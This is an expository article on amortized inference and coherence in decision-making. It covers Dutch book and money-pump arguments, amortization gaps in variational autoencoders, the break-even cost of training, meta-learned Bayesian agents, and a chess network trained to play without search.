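# Amortized inference and learning coherent behavior during training

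## What coherence is and why it costs computation

Amortized inference is a technique in statistics and machine learning in which an engineer trains a function, usually a neural network, to output answers directly instead of running a separate calculation for every question. The training takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and each answer afterwards takes little. The name comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes a large cost by spreading it over years of use.

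An agent (a person or program that makes choices) is coherent when its probabilities, preferences or choices fit together, so that one probability measure, one utility function or both could account for all of them. An agent can try to achieve this by working out each decision from scratch, taking its other commitments into account. Alternatively, training can shape an agent whose quick answers already fit together, so that most of the computation needed for coherence happens before the agent makes its first real decision. How well training can do this depends on what coherence requires, which differs slightly between probabilities, preferences and plans.

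### Probabilities

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.6 and the probability of no rain at 0.5. A probability measure is never negative, gives certainty the number 1, and adds up over events that exclude each other, so it cannot assign both of these numbers, which add up to 1.1. At these odds, the forecaster should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. A bettor can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.10 and pay out only $1 whatever the weather. If the numbers added up to 0.9, the bettor could profit by buying both tickets instead. Philosophers use the term Dutch book for a set of bets at an agent's own stated odds that loses the agent money whatever happens.

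In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book can be made against a set of forecasts exactly when the forecasts are incoherent. Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026) states a version of this result for a finite list of events, each with a stated probability between 0 and 1. No Dutch book exists against these probabilities if and only if they extend to a probability measure over every event that "and", "or" and "not" can build from the list. If the probabilities come from a single measure, every bet at those odds has an average payoff of zero under that measure, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that averages zero cannot make a profit in every outcome, so there is no Dutch book. Conversely, the coherent lists of probabilities form a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes. A flat plane can separate any list outside the set from the set, and the plane's coefficients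 give the stakes of a Dutch book.

The theorem sorts forecasts into coherent and incoherent, without degrees. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure the degree by the arbitrage profit, which is the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee against the stated probabilities:

arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

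Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake on it, negative for a bet against. The index j runs over the finest outcomes the events distinguish, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The inner minimum finds the worst outcome for the bettor, and the outer maximum finds the stakes that make this worst case as profitable as possible.

Their worked example uses a language model's forecasts of a stock's return on the next day. The model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between minus one standard deviation and zero, and 0.3833 to a return between zero and plus one. It gave 0.8167 to the whole range from minus one to plus one, though the parts sum to only 0.7833. A bettor can exploit this gap by buying a ticket on each part and selling one on the whole, with a third of a unit staked on each ticket. If the return lands in either part, the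 winning ticket pays exactly what the bettor owes on the whole. Otherwise, nobody owes anything. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011 per unit staked.

Andrews and Sarkar prove that the arbitrage profit also equals the smallest shift that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a shift is the largest change to any one probability. Moving each of the three numbers by about 0.011 makes them coherent. In the rain example, the smallest shift is 0.05, which changes the forecasts to 0.55 and 0.45.

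A low arbitrage profit does not show that a forecaster is accurate. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Arbitrage profit also depends on which events the tester asks about, and adding events can raise it but never lower it.

### Preferences and plans

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a professor in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The professor prefers A to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) because of the prestige, and for the same reason prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But C pays so much more than A that the professor prefers C to A. A corrupt dean charges $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. A money pump is a series of trades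 like this one, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with what it started with but less money. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. No utility function fits this professor's preferences, because A's number would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's.

A professor who knew the whole scheme in advance could escape it by reasoning backward. At the last offer the professor would pay to get A back, so accepting the second trade means ending up with A less some money. The professor prefers C to that, and so stops at C. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first demands a small payment for letting the professor keep A and go home. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, and if the professor refuses again, the dean offers to swap A for C. The professor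 would accept C at the last stage, so the choice at the middle stage is between B and C, and the professor would take B. The choice at the start is therefore between paying to keep A and ending up with B, and the professor prefers A even at a small price. The professor ends up paying for a contract that he or she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. The extra computation of looking ahead does not repair the preferences in this case.

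According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, a series of choices over time can serve a person's concerns badly even when each choice seems well suited to them. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) gives a numerical example of an agent with a present bias, which counts the cost of its next step in full and everything after that at half. A project takes two steps, costing 1 and then 4, and finishing it brings a reward of 7. At first the agent puts the cost at 1 + 4/2 = 3 and the reward at 7/2 = 3.5, so it starts. After the first step, the project hasn't changed, but the agent now counts the cost of 4 in full against a reward it still counts as 3.5, so it quits. It ends up 1 behind, when finishing would have left it 2 ahead and never starting would have left it at zero.

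In another of their examples, the same kind of agent chooses a route through a network, recalculating the best way forward at every junction. Its route has a total cost of 26, compared with 20 for a consistent planner. So recalculating at every decision is not enough for coherence, because the calculations also have to apply the same standard.

### What a utility function can account for

A representation theorem gives conditions on behavior that hold if and only if some probability measure, some utility function or both could account for that behavior. The best-known theorem concerns expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. An agent's preferences among gambles follow expected utility if and only if they meet four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two gambles, with ties allowed. Transitivity requires an agent that prefers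 A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Independence requires that mixing the same third gamble into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. Continuity, roughly, rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. The utility function describes the agent's preferences, but the agent need not store utilities or calculate with them. As Andrews points out, many utility functions may fit the same finite set of choices.

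This looseness invites the objection that any behavior maximizes something. Whatever an agent did, it maximized the utility function that assigns 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other. On this view, the professor who lost $60 simply preferred to give the dean $20 three times. The objection is correct but limited, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence. Gustafsson faces the same problem, since every sequence of choices counts as rational if people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like.

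Calling behavior coherent is informative only once we specify which outcomes matter. The Alignment Forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* shows this with a short proof. Suppose an agent can move from any state of the world to any other in one step, and only the final state matters. If the agent always stays put, then starting in state X it stays there when it could have moved to Y, which is optimal only if X is worth at least as much as Y. Starting in Y, it stays there too, which is optimal only if Y is worth at least as much as X. This holds for every pair of states, so always staying put is optimal only if all final states are worth the same. If rewards can also attach to the steps along the way, the result no longer holds, because for any rule, some choice of rewards makes it optimal. The proof covers only a world without chance, but the need to specify outcomes first seems to hold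 more widely.

Another objection is that an incoherent agent may not lose anything by being incoherent. The representation theorem for expected utility connects axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve trades or losses. De Finetti's theorem does involve losses, but it constrains only probabilities. Showing that an agent loses by violating an axiom takes a further argument, and for the completeness axiom that argument is open to doubt. Imagine an agent that cannot rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, even after the Paris salary is cut by $100. It might swap Paris for Rome and then Rome for the lower-paid Paris job, which it likes less than the job it started with. But its preferences don't force the second swap. It can adopt the rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. If its definite preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming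 and it can reason backward, this rule protects it without ever requiring it to act against a preference. The agent then cannot be money-pumped, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

Gustafsson would reject the rule, since he holds that options an agent can no longer reach have no bearing on what it is rational to choose now. But a programmer can build a system that remembers what it turned down, whether or not that is rational, so the objection that lacking a utility function does not guarantee a loss looks sound for artificial agents. Cyclic preferences and incoherent odds are worse, because the losing trades follow from preferences or odds the agent already accepts. Even then, the agent may not lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that an agent with incoherent odds may never meet a clever bettor and can always refuse to bet.

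### Where the computation goes

Incoherence is a conflict between answers. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6, no mistake is visible until someone asks for the probability of no rain. An agent that wants to avoid incoherence therefore has to compare each answer with many others, including answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. Ten options make 45 pairs to compare, and a thousand options make 499,500. Checking probabilities is harder because the number of joint outcomes grows exponentially with the number of questions. Andrews and Sarkar sort each day's stock return into four bins, which gives 4 possible outcomes for one day, 16 for two days and 256 for four. The time needed to find the arbitrage profit grows only moderately with the number of events and outcomes, but thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions already have more than a billion joint outcomes. For sufficiently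 rich questions, no general procedure can decide whether a given sentence is a logical truth, so no program can give probability 1 to exactly the sentences that logic guarantees.

AI Impacts adds that an agent may have trouble even detecting its incoherence if it lies in a logical relationship among all of the agent's preferences at once. The agent also has little reason to look for incoherence if the realistic chance of loss is small.

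An experiment by Andrews and Sarkar gives some idea of how much comparing answers improves coherence. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, a language model, for the probabilities of 14 related events concerning one stock's next-day return. When the model answered each question in a separate session, without seeing the other questions or answers, the probabilities were measurably incoherent. When all 14 questions went into a single query, the incoherence fell to roughly what rounding would produce. The experiment covered only one model and an easy set of events, all built from four bins, but the model could evidently make the numbers agree when it had them all together.

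A policy is a rule that maps each situation to a choice, and it normally receives questions separately. A chess program's policy maps a board position to a move, and a language model's policy maps a question to an answer. A policy is usually a trained network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer runs the network on example situations, scores the outputs and adjusts the weights to improve the scores. Deployment is the period of use after training, typically with the weights fixed. The training distribution is the range of situations in training and how often each occurs. For a weather network trained on English records, it includes a lot of drizzle and very few hurricanes.

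Decision-time computation is search, optimization or written reasoning done for a particular decision. A chess program does it when it examines thousands of continuations before moving, and a language model does it when it writes out intermediate steps before answering. A policy that answers immediately skips this work. If its answers are still coherent, and not by luck, then either its designers built the coherence into the network's architecture or training put it into the weights.

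## Amortized inference: computing once instead of for every question

Bayesian inference is the best-measured case of moving computation from the moment of decision into training. It starts from a prior, which gives each possible hidden cause a probability before any evidence comes in, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the evidence under each cause. Bayes's rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each cause given the evidence:

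p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x)

Here z is the hidden cause and x is the evidence. The total probability of the evidence, p(x), is the sum of p(z) p(x | z) over all possible causes.

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, gave volunteers a puzzle that can illustrate the rule. An enemy is trying to bribe the officers of an army. The general defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 if their superior stays loyal. Suppose both officers under a certain captain have defected. The captain's prior probability of defecting is 0.5. The probability that both officers defect is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the captain defected and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if not. Weighting each by the prior of 0.5 gives p(x) = 0.245 + 0.045 = 0.29. The posterior probability that the captain defected is 0.245/0.29, or about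 0.845.

An agent that answers every question this way, from one prior and one likelihood, is coherent because all its answers come from a single probability measure. The difficulty is computing p(x). The captain's sum has two terms, but each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of terms. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) explain in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* that listing all the causes works only when there are not too many. When the causes are continuous, the sum becomes an integral that we generally cannot calculate exactly.

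The usual fallback is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a long series of random samples whose distribution approaches the posterior. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) calls it the gold standard, but MCMC has to be rerun from scratch for each new dataset.

### Where the term comes from

One of the earliest uses of the term "amortized inference" is in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (2013), by Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman. They wanted to know how people can recognize words and objects within a few hundred milliseconds, despite "the expense of coherent probabilistic inference". They answered that people, like robots, solve many similar problems and can do part of the work for all of them in advance.

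The method learns to run a model backward. In one example, the model computes how much light reaches the eye from a surface, given how strongly the surface is lit and how much light it reflects. A stochastic inverse is a learned rule that runs the other way, from the light to likely values of these two causes. A program can estimate such rules from samples, in the simplest case by counting how often each cause occurred with each observation.

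With enough samples, the estimates converge on the correct probabilities, but with few samples they may be biased. Stuhlmüller and colleagues therefore used the inverses to propose moves for an MCMC sampler, which can reject bad proposals. In a test with 120 variables, a sampler using proposals that changed up to 20 variables at once did worse than an ordinary sampler after little training, but better after more training.

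Gershman and Goodman then looked for this kind of reuse in people. In the army puzzle, someone who already has the figure of 0.845 for the captain can quickly calculate the general's probability of defecting as 0.845 × 0.7 + 0.155 × 0.3, or about 0.64. (The 0.7 and 0.3 also apply from captain to general because each officer starts at even odds.) In their first experiment, 146 people answered six questions about the army, and the answer to one was a useful step toward answering a harder one. When the easier question came first, people's answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28, but there was no significant correlation when it came last. In a second experiment, answering the easier question first also made people faster at the harder one. The differences between the two groups only just reached statistical significance, so the evidence is suggestive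 rather than strong.

### Approximating one posterior at a time

Modern amortized inference builds on variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with the closest match from a family of simpler distributions. A common choice is the family of Gaussians (bell curves) that treat each hidden quantity as independent of the others. Each member, written q, is fully described by a mean and a variance for each quantity.

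Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log [q(z) / p(z | x)] when z is drawn from q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute it directly, because it contains the very posterior that is out of reach. But Bayes's rule implies that, for every z,

log p(x) = log [p(z) p(x | z) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / p(z | x)]

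Averaging both sides over q gives

log p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(z | x))

The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It contains only the prior, the likelihood and q, all of which are available. Since the KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO is never higher than log p(x). Since log p(x) doesn't depend on q, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. A computer can therefore search for the best q by maximizing the ELBO, without calculating the posterior.

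For the captain, log p(x) is log 0.29, or −1.238. If q gives defection a probability of 0.5, the ELBO is −1.561. The difference, 0.323 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is the divergence between q and the true posterior. It falls to zero when q gives defection its true posterior probability, 0.845.

Each new piece of evidence needs its own search. In the image experiments in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018), every image needed a separate search, which stopped only after about a thousand steps without improvement.

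### One network for all the questions

Amortized variational inference replaces these separate searches with one network. The network takes the evidence as input and outputs the mean and variance that a search would have aimed for. Training raises the average ELBO over many examples. The trained network can then process new evidence in a single quick pass, as Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman point out in *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*.

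The best-known example is the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It has two networks. The decoder is the model of the world and turns a short list of hidden numbers into, say, an image of a handwritten digit. The encoder performs the inference by turning an image into a posterior over the hidden numbers. Both networks train together on the same ELBO.

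Another branch, amortized Bayesian inference, usually trains on simulations. A program draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and trains a network to give high probability to the parameters that produced the data. A scientist then gives the trained network real data. *From Mice to Trains* (Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to graphs (sets of nodes and links), such as records of contact between wild mice.

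### What the shared network loses

Let q be the network's answer for a given x, and let q* be the best answer in the same family for that x. The total shortfall, or inference gap, then splits into two parts:

log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [log p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)]

The first bracket is the approximation gap, the loss from using a simple family of distributions. The second is the amortization gap, the loss from using the trained function's answer instead of the best one in that family.

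Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps on three sets of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and a simplified version of CIFAR-10 (color photographs). They used a simple Gaussian family and a more flexible one. They also repeated the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tests using a larger encoder with 500 units per layer instead of 200. The table gives their results in nats, all on training images.

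| Images and family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization gap, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| MNIST, flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST, flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 3.76 |
| CIFAR-10, simple | 14.75 | 37.47 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | not tested |

The approximation and amortization gaps are about equal on the digits, but most of the loss on the photographs comes from amortization. The flexible family nearly eliminated the approximation gap on the photographs, yet the total loss fell only from 52.22 to 43.72 nats.

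The approximation gaps are small partly because the two networks are trained together. Cremer and colleagues found that the decoder adapts until its true posteriors fit the family that the encoder uses. So a small gap may only mean that the model of the world has become simple enough for quick answers to fit it. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) treats this adaptation as a defect because a limited encoder restricts the decoder, though it still describes the amortization gap as often larger than the approximation gap.

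*From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) divides the loss more finely by adding an optimization gap, the shortfall that arises when training has not found the encoder's best weights. Cremer's measurements include this in the amortization gap. More training can reduce the optimization gap, but reducing the rest of the amortization gap requires a different network.

*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies encoders that summarize a set of data points by averaging them, which discards information about the correct variance. An encoder that also averages products of features keeps that information. In the paper's measurements, doubling the number of data points cut the variance part of the gap by about 43% with plain averaging and about 70% when products were included.

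For some problems no encoder is good enough. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, point out that an encoder is a function, so it gives identical observations identical posteriors. This does no harm when each observation has its own hidden cause and the observations are otherwise alike. In one such example, the encoder has to learn only three numbers, however many observations there are. But in a hidden Markov model, each hidden state depends on the one before. Suppose the hidden state is the weather and the observation is whether someone carries an umbrella. An umbrella after a week of storms should then give a different posterior from an umbrella after a week of sun. Margossian and Blei show that in such models the gap remains however expressive the encoder is, even if it is also given more of the surrounding observations.

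### Data the network has not met

An encoder can be nearly perfect on its training examples and still do badly on new ones. In *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) define the generalization gap to measure this problem. They imagine an encoder that gives the best answer in its family for every training image, and so has no amortization gap on those images. The generalization gap is this encoder's average shortfall on new images. A more flexible family does not solve the problem, since the extra flexibility may only improve the fit to the training images.

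To measure this gap, they kept a trained decoder fixed and trained the encoder further on the test images, which is possible in an experiment but rarely in real use. As the original training went on, the test score worsened only slightly with this encoder but much more with the ordinary one. The encoder therefore accounted for most of the overfitting, in which a network fits peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

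Researchers disagree about whether a more expressive encoder is a good idea. In the table above, the larger encoder reduces the amortization gap in all four comparisons. But Cremer and colleagues found that it overfit when tested on held-out clothing images. It did clearly worse than an ordinary encoder with a flexible variational family, although the two decoders modeled the images about equally well.

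Shu, Bui and colleagues argue in *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) for restricting the encoder. One of their methods adds random noise to the encoder's input during training, which pushes it to give similar images similar posteriors. On test images, this reduced the inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats for MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 for a set of silhouettes. For Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56. The decoder's score on test images improved for all three datasets.

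These results conflict less than they seem to, because a larger encoder helps on training images, while restricting it helps on test images. Both could be explained by the encoder having too few examples. Zhang and colleagues address the shortage directly by having the decoder generate extra training images for the encoder. On black-and-white MNIST, an equal mixture of real and generated images reduced the storage needed for a test image from 0.200 to 0.187 bits per pixel, or about ten bits per image, compared with 0.191 for the best noise setting. This works only if the generated images look enough like real ones, and generated images alone gave worse results than the mixture.

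In amortized Bayesian inference, a simulator can supply as many examples as the budget allows. This mostly removes the shortage of examples, but the answers then depend on how well the simulator matches reality. Jedhoff and colleagues, who simulated 480,000 graphs for one of their tests, warn that a mismatch between simulated and real graphs will systematically bias the posterior.

### When training pays for itself

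Suppose training takes 1,000,000 units of computation, direct inference takes 100 units per question, and the trained network takes 1 unit per question. The network saves 99 units per question, so it makes up for the computation used in training after about 10,100 questions (1,000,000/99). Including training, amortized inference averages 1,001 units per question over 1,000 questions, about ten times as much as direct inference, but only 2 units per question over a million questions.

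*Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) notes that the break-even point in practice depends heavily on the problem. In a medical imaging example from *ASPIRE* (2024), training takes 9,000 runs of a physics simulation and each case takes 8 more, while a direct method takes 600 per case. The amortized method therefore needs fewer runs in total after about 15 cases. In a simplified test by Jedhoff and colleagues, training took 38.85 minutes and inference for 500 graphs then took 0.92 seconds, while MCMC took 33.43 minutes for the same graphs, so the break-even point is near 580 graphs. The network's parameter estimates closely matched those from MCMC, but its probabilities for the log-likelihood were less reliable.

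This calculation applies only if the two methods' answers are equally good. If the harm from errors in the network's answers is equivalent to 50 units per question, the saving falls to 49 units and the break-even point doubles to about 20,400 questions. If the harm is equivalent to 99 units or more, no number of questions is enough to break even.

The arithmetic also assumes that the questions resemble those in training. Li and colleagues ran a simple check for this on four problems, flagging any dataset that lay farther from the center of the training data than 95% of the training datasets did. In three of the problems, between 85% and 95% of the datasets passed. In the fourth, where they deliberately drew the test data from a wider range than the training data, only 52% passed. If direct inference has to redo the other 48% in the example above, the break-even point rises to about 19,600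 questions. A dataset that passes can still get a poor answer. If the world changes so much that the network needs retraining, the count toward break-even starts again from zero.

A lookup table would avoid some of these problems. It stores the answers to past questions, and each stored answer is as good as the calculation that produced it. When a question is not in the table, the agent gets no answer and can use direct inference instead. However, there are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 784 pixels, so any table would lack nearly all of them. A network can handle new images because its weights capture regularities that the training images share. But it also gives an equally definite answer for an image unlike anything in training. Li and colleagues write that amortized estimators have no guarantees or known error bounds for data outside the range that the model can produce.

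Much of the work from 2026 tries to reduce this risk. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) proves that a single outlier can distort the posterior without limit in one standard method, where a network learns the likelihood, and offers an amortized method without this weakness. In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) adjust the data summary that is fed into the trained network, without changing the network itself.

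*Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses a coherence condition as a training signal. By Bayes's rule, the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, equals p(x), which is the same for all parameter values. If the ratio varies across parameter values when computed with the network's posterior, the network is wrong somewhere, and training can penalize the variation. This works on real data whose correct parameters are unknown, and the paper reports substantially more accurate posteriors than training on simulations alone. But the penalty only trains the network to match the posterior that the prior and likelihood imply, so it cannot correct a mistake in either.

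## The argument that a trained policy can pay for coherence in advance

Amortization works for choices much as it does for beliefs, except that the trained network is a policy and outputs a choice instead of a posterior.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, separates two ways of choosing in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer evaluates options for the decision at hand and takes the best one it finds:

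choice(x) = the option a that maximizes U(x, a)

Here x is the situation and U scores each option in it. Millidge's standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, in which a chess program explores possible continuations before every move, focusing mostly on the promising ones.

An amortized optimizer does its optimizing earlier. Training looks for the weights φ that make the network's outputs match known good solutions as closely as possible, and the agent then does whatever the network outputs:

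φ* = the weights φ that minimize the average of L(f_φ(x), y) over the training examples (x, y)

choice(x) = f_φ*(x)

The solution y might be a strong player's move, and L is the penalty for missing it. Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, may have no list of solutions. Rewards then guide the changes to the weights, but the finished policy does not have to calculate expected rewards when it acts.

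A tree search needs only the rules of chess and enough computation to play arbitrarily well, but an amortized player has to train on millions of games. With more computation, a direct optimizer gets closer to the best move, while an amortized optimizer gets closer to the solutions in its training data, which may not be the best ones. In situations unlike its training data, the amortized optimizer's performance depends entirely on how well its network generalizes. Millidge expects advanced AI to mix the two methods, as people do when they handle familiar tasks by habit and plan for difficult new ones.

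Readers of the post doubted that the distinction is so sharp. A network trained to output good moves may learn to search internally, because searching is sometimes the best way to find them. Millidge accepts this but thinks current networks are poorly suited to internal search, since a single pass has a fixed number of steps and no loops. One commenter replied that nobody knows what kind of network a search requires.

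Evidence from chess partly supports the commenter. Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself. They found that the network represents later moves of a correct line within a single pass, and that interfering with this information makes the correct first move less likely. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports the same pattern in puzzles that the network gets wrong.

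Others see direct and amortized optimization as the ends of a spectrum. A chess program may run a trained network on each legal move and play the one rated highest, which is a search one move deep. A language model that writes out its reasoning feeds each word back into the network, which gives it the loops that a single pass lacks. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) trains a chess policy to look ahead without a handcrafted search algorithm.

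Both objections seem right, but they don't undermine the argument that the computation needed for coherence can be done in advance, during training. That argument requires each decision to take a small, fixed amount of computation, and whether that computation resembles a search doesn't affect the amount.

### Four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. A coherent policy exists that the network can represent.
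2. Training selects this policy, or one close to it.
3. The policy's coherence carries over to the situations and combinations of choices that it meets in use.
4. Goals and the environment stay stable for long enough, and over enough decisions, to repay the training.

Therefore, the cost of coherence per decision becomes small, as the cost per question does in amortized inference.

Premise 1 is false if the coherent choice depends on information the network never receives or cannot retain, like the past week's weather in the umbrella example. It is also false if finding that choice takes more steps than the network performs in one pass.

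A network with enough capacity and data whose choices still conflict in the situations it trained on would be evidence against premise 2. How close the network has to come to a coherent policy depends on what it outputs. For probabilities, Andrews and Sarkar's theorem guarantees that if every stated probability is within 0.01 of a coherent set, the arbitrage profit is at most 0.01. Small errors can do more harm in choices. If three options are worth almost the same, tiny errors in comparing them can make an agent's preferences cyclic. Each trade in a money pump then costs the agent very little, but the agent may go around the cycle any number of times.

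A policy is a counterexample to premise 3 if its choices fit together in training but conflict in use. This includes policies whose choices in new situations are each good on their own but together make a bad plan.

Premise 4 fails if the goals or the environment change before the break-even point. A network that learns by copying a direct optimizer can't break even until it has made at least as many decisions as it had training examples, because producing each example takes as much computation as making one decision directly.

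### Agents trained to act like Bayesians

The best evidence for the first two premises comes from memory-based meta-learning, which trains a network with memory on many short tasks from the same family. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reviews the method and explains why it should produce Bayesian behavior.

Suppose a network has to predict flips of a coin without being given the coin's bias. At the start of each episode, the network's memory is cleared and a new bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Before each flip, the network outputs a probability for heads, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual result. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss over many episodes.

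Of all the episodes that begin heads, heads, tails, 60% continue with heads. The prediction with the lowest average loss after this opening is therefore 0.6. This is also the Bayesian answer, since Bayes's rule with a uniform prior gives (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). The same holds after every other opening. If ξ is the true distribution of flip sequences across episodes and π is the network's distribution, then

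average loss of π − average loss of ξ = KL(ξ ‖ π)

The difference is zero only if π and ξ are identical. A network that reaches the minimum makes the same predictions as an ideal Bayesian reasoner without explicitly calculating a posterior. During an episode, its weights stay fixed and only its memory changes.

The predictions are also coherent, in that a single prior over the coin's bias can account for all of them. Under any such prior, the prediction depends only on how many heads and tails have come up, so no prior could account for a network that predicted differently after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. Training contains no explicit rule against this, but any such difference raises the loss.

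In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 families of tasks for which they could calculate the optimal behavior. In ten of them, the network predicted coin flips or other random quantities. In the other four, it repeatedly chose between two levers with unknown payoffs, and had to balance trying out both levers against using the one that seemed better. Each training episode lasted 20 steps. Across ten training runs per family, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. In illustrative episodes, they continued to do so for ten steps beyond the training length.

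Mikulik and colleagues also examined the networks' memory and found that it generally holds the totals an optimal agent would keep, but apparently with some unnecessary detail. They suspect that a network may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, even though the order is irrelevant.

Replacing the memory with a short window of recent observations sharply reduced performance. A longer window restored almost all of the lost performance in some tasks, but in others the improvement leveled off. Premise 1 predicts this, since the optimal policy needs information that a short window discards.

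These strong results come from tasks that don't need amortization. The coin-flipping network trained for ten million steps to learn a rule that can be computed with two counters and a division. Mikulik and colleagues chose such tasks because they needed a known optimum for comparison, and they warn that in more complex cases the network may lack the capacity to represent the optimal policy, or training may not converge to it.

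Later experiments extended the results to harder tasks. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) cite networks that performed almost optimally even when the source of the data changed without notice, or when short computer programs generated the data. They think the Bayesian account also helps explain how large language models adapt to a prompt, but say it may not fully apply because of limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs.

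In their own experiments, they trained networks on coins with uniformly distributed biases and then switched to a new family of tasks, in which the probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. After ten heads in a row, an optimal agent for the new family predicts heads with a probability of about 0.80, but the rule learned from the original coins gives 11/12, or about 0.92. An introductory sequence of flips can't solve this problem, because evidence can turn a uniform prior into a belief centered on one bias but not into an even split between two. Changing the weights can solve it, but that requires more training.

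So the network can remain perfectly coherent while using a prior that no longer fits the world, and the mismatch may not make it more cautious. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents trained this way act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain to be.

### Chess without search

Chess is a much harder test because the best move depends on long sequences of later moves and almost every game reaches new positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to reproduce, without explicit search, the results of Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on search.

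The training data came from 10 million games that people played on Lichess, which contained about 530 million different positions. The chess engine Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning for every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one machine about 8,864 days. The largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict which of 128 equal bands each estimate fell into. To play, it rates every legal move and chooses the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

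The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, getting every move right in each. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training data. In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 on Elo, the standard scale of chess strength, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%. But it rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. It also rated 2299 in a separate tournament, where the version of Stockfish it had learned from rated 2711.

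Ruoss and colleagues describe the rating against human players as grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the term "grandmaster" because online ratings are well above in-person ratings and nobody has tested such networks in slow games.

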